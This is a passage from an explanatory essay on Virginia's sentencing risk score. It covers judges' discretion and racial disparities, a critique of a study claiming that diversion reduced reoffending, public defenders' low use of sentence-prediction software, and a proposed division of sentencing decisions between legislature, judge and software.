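Leniency towards the young is a defensible reason to override the score, but judges' discretion also had effects that are much harder to defend. In the same comparison in the appendix, Black offenders received sentences about 12 per cent longer than others with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The judges may have known relevant facts that the data omit, but a gap of that size needs an explanation. Discretion that protects young offenders can also harm Black offenders. For a young Black offender, the two effects may partly cancel out, which would make each harder to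 notice.

The published study also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people's sentences would have risen, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that the published article also predicted a small increase in reoffending. The benefit depends partly on assumptions about the people above the cutoff. The appendix simulates four other versions of strict adherence, and average sentences fell in all four, but the share of people incarcerated fell in only three.

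### Did following the advice reduce reoffending?

Another study of Virginia's score reached a more favourable conclusion. Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, a management scholar, and two co-authors examined more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny (theft). A Tulane University press release from January 2024, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, calls the score "AI", although it is the same kind of points sheet. A recommendation for diversion made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average.

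This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that overall incarceration did not fall, because Ho's figures cover only people who received a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac also counted people who did not receive one, some of whom got harsher sentences.

Ho also found that when the score recommended diversion, Black offenders received about 6 per cent fewer alternative punishments than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Since the score made the same recommendation for both groups, the disparity arose when judges decided whether to follow it. A commission that checked only the score for racial bias would miss this disparity.

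According to the press release, when the score recommended an alternative punishment, about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7 per cent if the judge jailed them instead. Ho concluded that following the advice reduces reoffending.

The comparison does not prove this, because the judges chose whom to jail. Suppose they see 1,000 low-scoring offenders, half of whom have a stable home and half of whom use drugs every day. The judges know these facts, which the score does not record, so they put the first half on probation and jail the second. The following numbers are invented.

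| | Judge's choice | Reoffended | Would have reoffended on probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with a stable home | Probation | 70 (14%) | 70 (14%) |
| 500 who use drugs daily | Jail | 130 (26%) | 150 (30%) |

The records would show reoffending rates of 14 and 26 per cent, almost exactly what Ho reports. Yet in this example jail prevented 20 people from reoffending, and following the score's recommendation every time would have raised the total from 200 to 220. Other invented numbers would produce the same records but make jail harmful. The two percentages alone cannot show whether jail helped or harmed, because they compare different people as well as different sentences.

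Comparing people just above and below the cutoff is fairer, because they are alike except for the tick. Stevenson and Doleac used this comparison in 2019 to estimate the effect of incarceration itself, and found that it reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This is partly because people commit few crimes outside while they are locked up. The estimate is in the opposite direction from Ho's conclusion, but it applies only to people near the cutoff, so jail might still make the lowest-risk offenders more likely to reoffend.

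The size of the gap is uncertain too. Kasavaraju, in *Sentencing Fairness and Crime Prediction*, cites a working paper by the same team for rates of 14.11 and 17.32 per cent, not 14 and 25.71. The objection applies to either pair. There is a good case for diverting low-risk people even if it does not reduce reoffending, because it spares them jail and saves the state money. The case holds as long as diversion does not increase reoffending by more than those benefits justify.

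### Lawyers who barely used a better predictor

Software can also predict sentences rather than crimes. A defence lawyer whose client has been offered a plea deal needs to know what sentence the judge would probably impose if the client refused. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Stevenson, gave software that makes this prediction to public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer (*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, 2026).

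The public defenders had said they were very interested in the software, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected their clients' sentences.

Interviews suggested several reasons. Busy lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted software that lacked information they had, even though it predicted better than they did. Ethical questions about the software's design also reduced their trust. For example, the designers of any such tool must decide whether to include the client's race. If judges punish Black offenders more harshly, including race will make the forecast more accurate, but a lawyer who relies on it may advise a Black client to accept a worse deal.

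The experiment shows that greater accuracy and a favourable first impression are not enough to get people to use a machine. It does not show whether clients would have done better if their lawyers had used the machine. To find out, a public defenders' office would have to include the forecast in the normal file, so that lawyers see it without opening another program, and tell them which facts the forecast omits.

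### Who should do what

The four aims of sentencing conflict, so the best division of work depends on which view of punishment a legislature adopts. The table compares the view that only desert matters with Morris's view that risk also matters, within limits set by desert.

| Part of the decision | Only desert matters | Risk matters within limits set by desert |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects the records; lawyers and a probation officer add the circumstances of the crime | The same, plus facts that predict reoffending |
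| Prediction | Not needed to set the sentence | A published score, tested locally, that gives a probability |
| Value judgement | The legislature ranks crimes by seriousness; the judge assesses blame | The legislature also sets the risk threshold and decides whether age may count |
| Choice | The judge, with software that flags sentences far from those in similar cases | The judge, who needs a specific reason to refuse diversion below the threshold |
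| Answering for the result | The judge, in written reasons that an appeal court can review | The judge for the sentence, and the legislature for the threshold |

If only desert matters, Daniel's judge should not see a risk score. She would probably give it some weight, and any weight would be too much. Software can still help her treat like cases alike. Suppose it shows that first- and second-time thieves who took goods of similar value usually received between four and eight months. If she is about to impose twelve, she should explain why or reconsider. The software cannot determine whether the usual sentences were just, and if Black offenders have received longer ones, the comparison should show this rather than present the average as correct. Deciding how much Daniel's youth reduces his blame is a moral judgement about one person, and he should be able to hear and challenge her reasons.

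In Morris's view, the judge should first decide the longest sentence Daniel deserves. If his youth lowers that maximum from nine months to six, his risk can then affect whether he serves six months, fewer or none, but no score can justify a seventh. Deciding in this order prevents the 13 points for youth from cancelling the leniency the law allows him for being young.

A legislature that takes this view should also replace Virginia's quota with a threshold set by weighing the harm of jail against the crimes it would prevent. Below the threshold, the judge should normally divert the offender, but she could refuse by citing a factor that the score omits and that has predicted reoffending in the past, such as threats against the victim. Above the threshold, she should still be free to divert, because the score does not measure blame. The form should state that a missing tick is not a reason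 for a harsher sentence, since Virginia's judges seem to have treated it as one.

This arrangement gives the machine more influence over lenient sentences than over severe ones. That fits the view that a court may punish offenders no more than they deserve, but it would not satisfy a strict retributivist, who thinks it is also unjust to let a thief off lightly because he is unlikely to steal again. It would not remove racial inequality either. In Virginia, white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black offenders with the same recommended sentence. The legislature could reduce that gap by leaving out facts such as unemployment, which widens the gap and involves no wrongdoing, as Virginia eventually did.

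The commission should publish how often each court refuses diversion, by race and age, and let offenders appeal refusals that lack a valid reason. It should also find out whether diversion works where it applies. The court could run a trial like the one in Dane County in cases where the judge would be content with either sentence. Such a trial would avoid the flaw in Ho's comparison.

The judges seem to have relied on the score less over time, so there is little sign that it weakened their own abilities. That could change if diversion below the threshold became routine, so the commission should sometimes have judges assess a low-risk case before they see the score. The commission also has to make sure that people who are diverted can get job training and adequate supervision. If Daniel's county offers neither, his judge may send him to jail even if the sheet recommends diversion.
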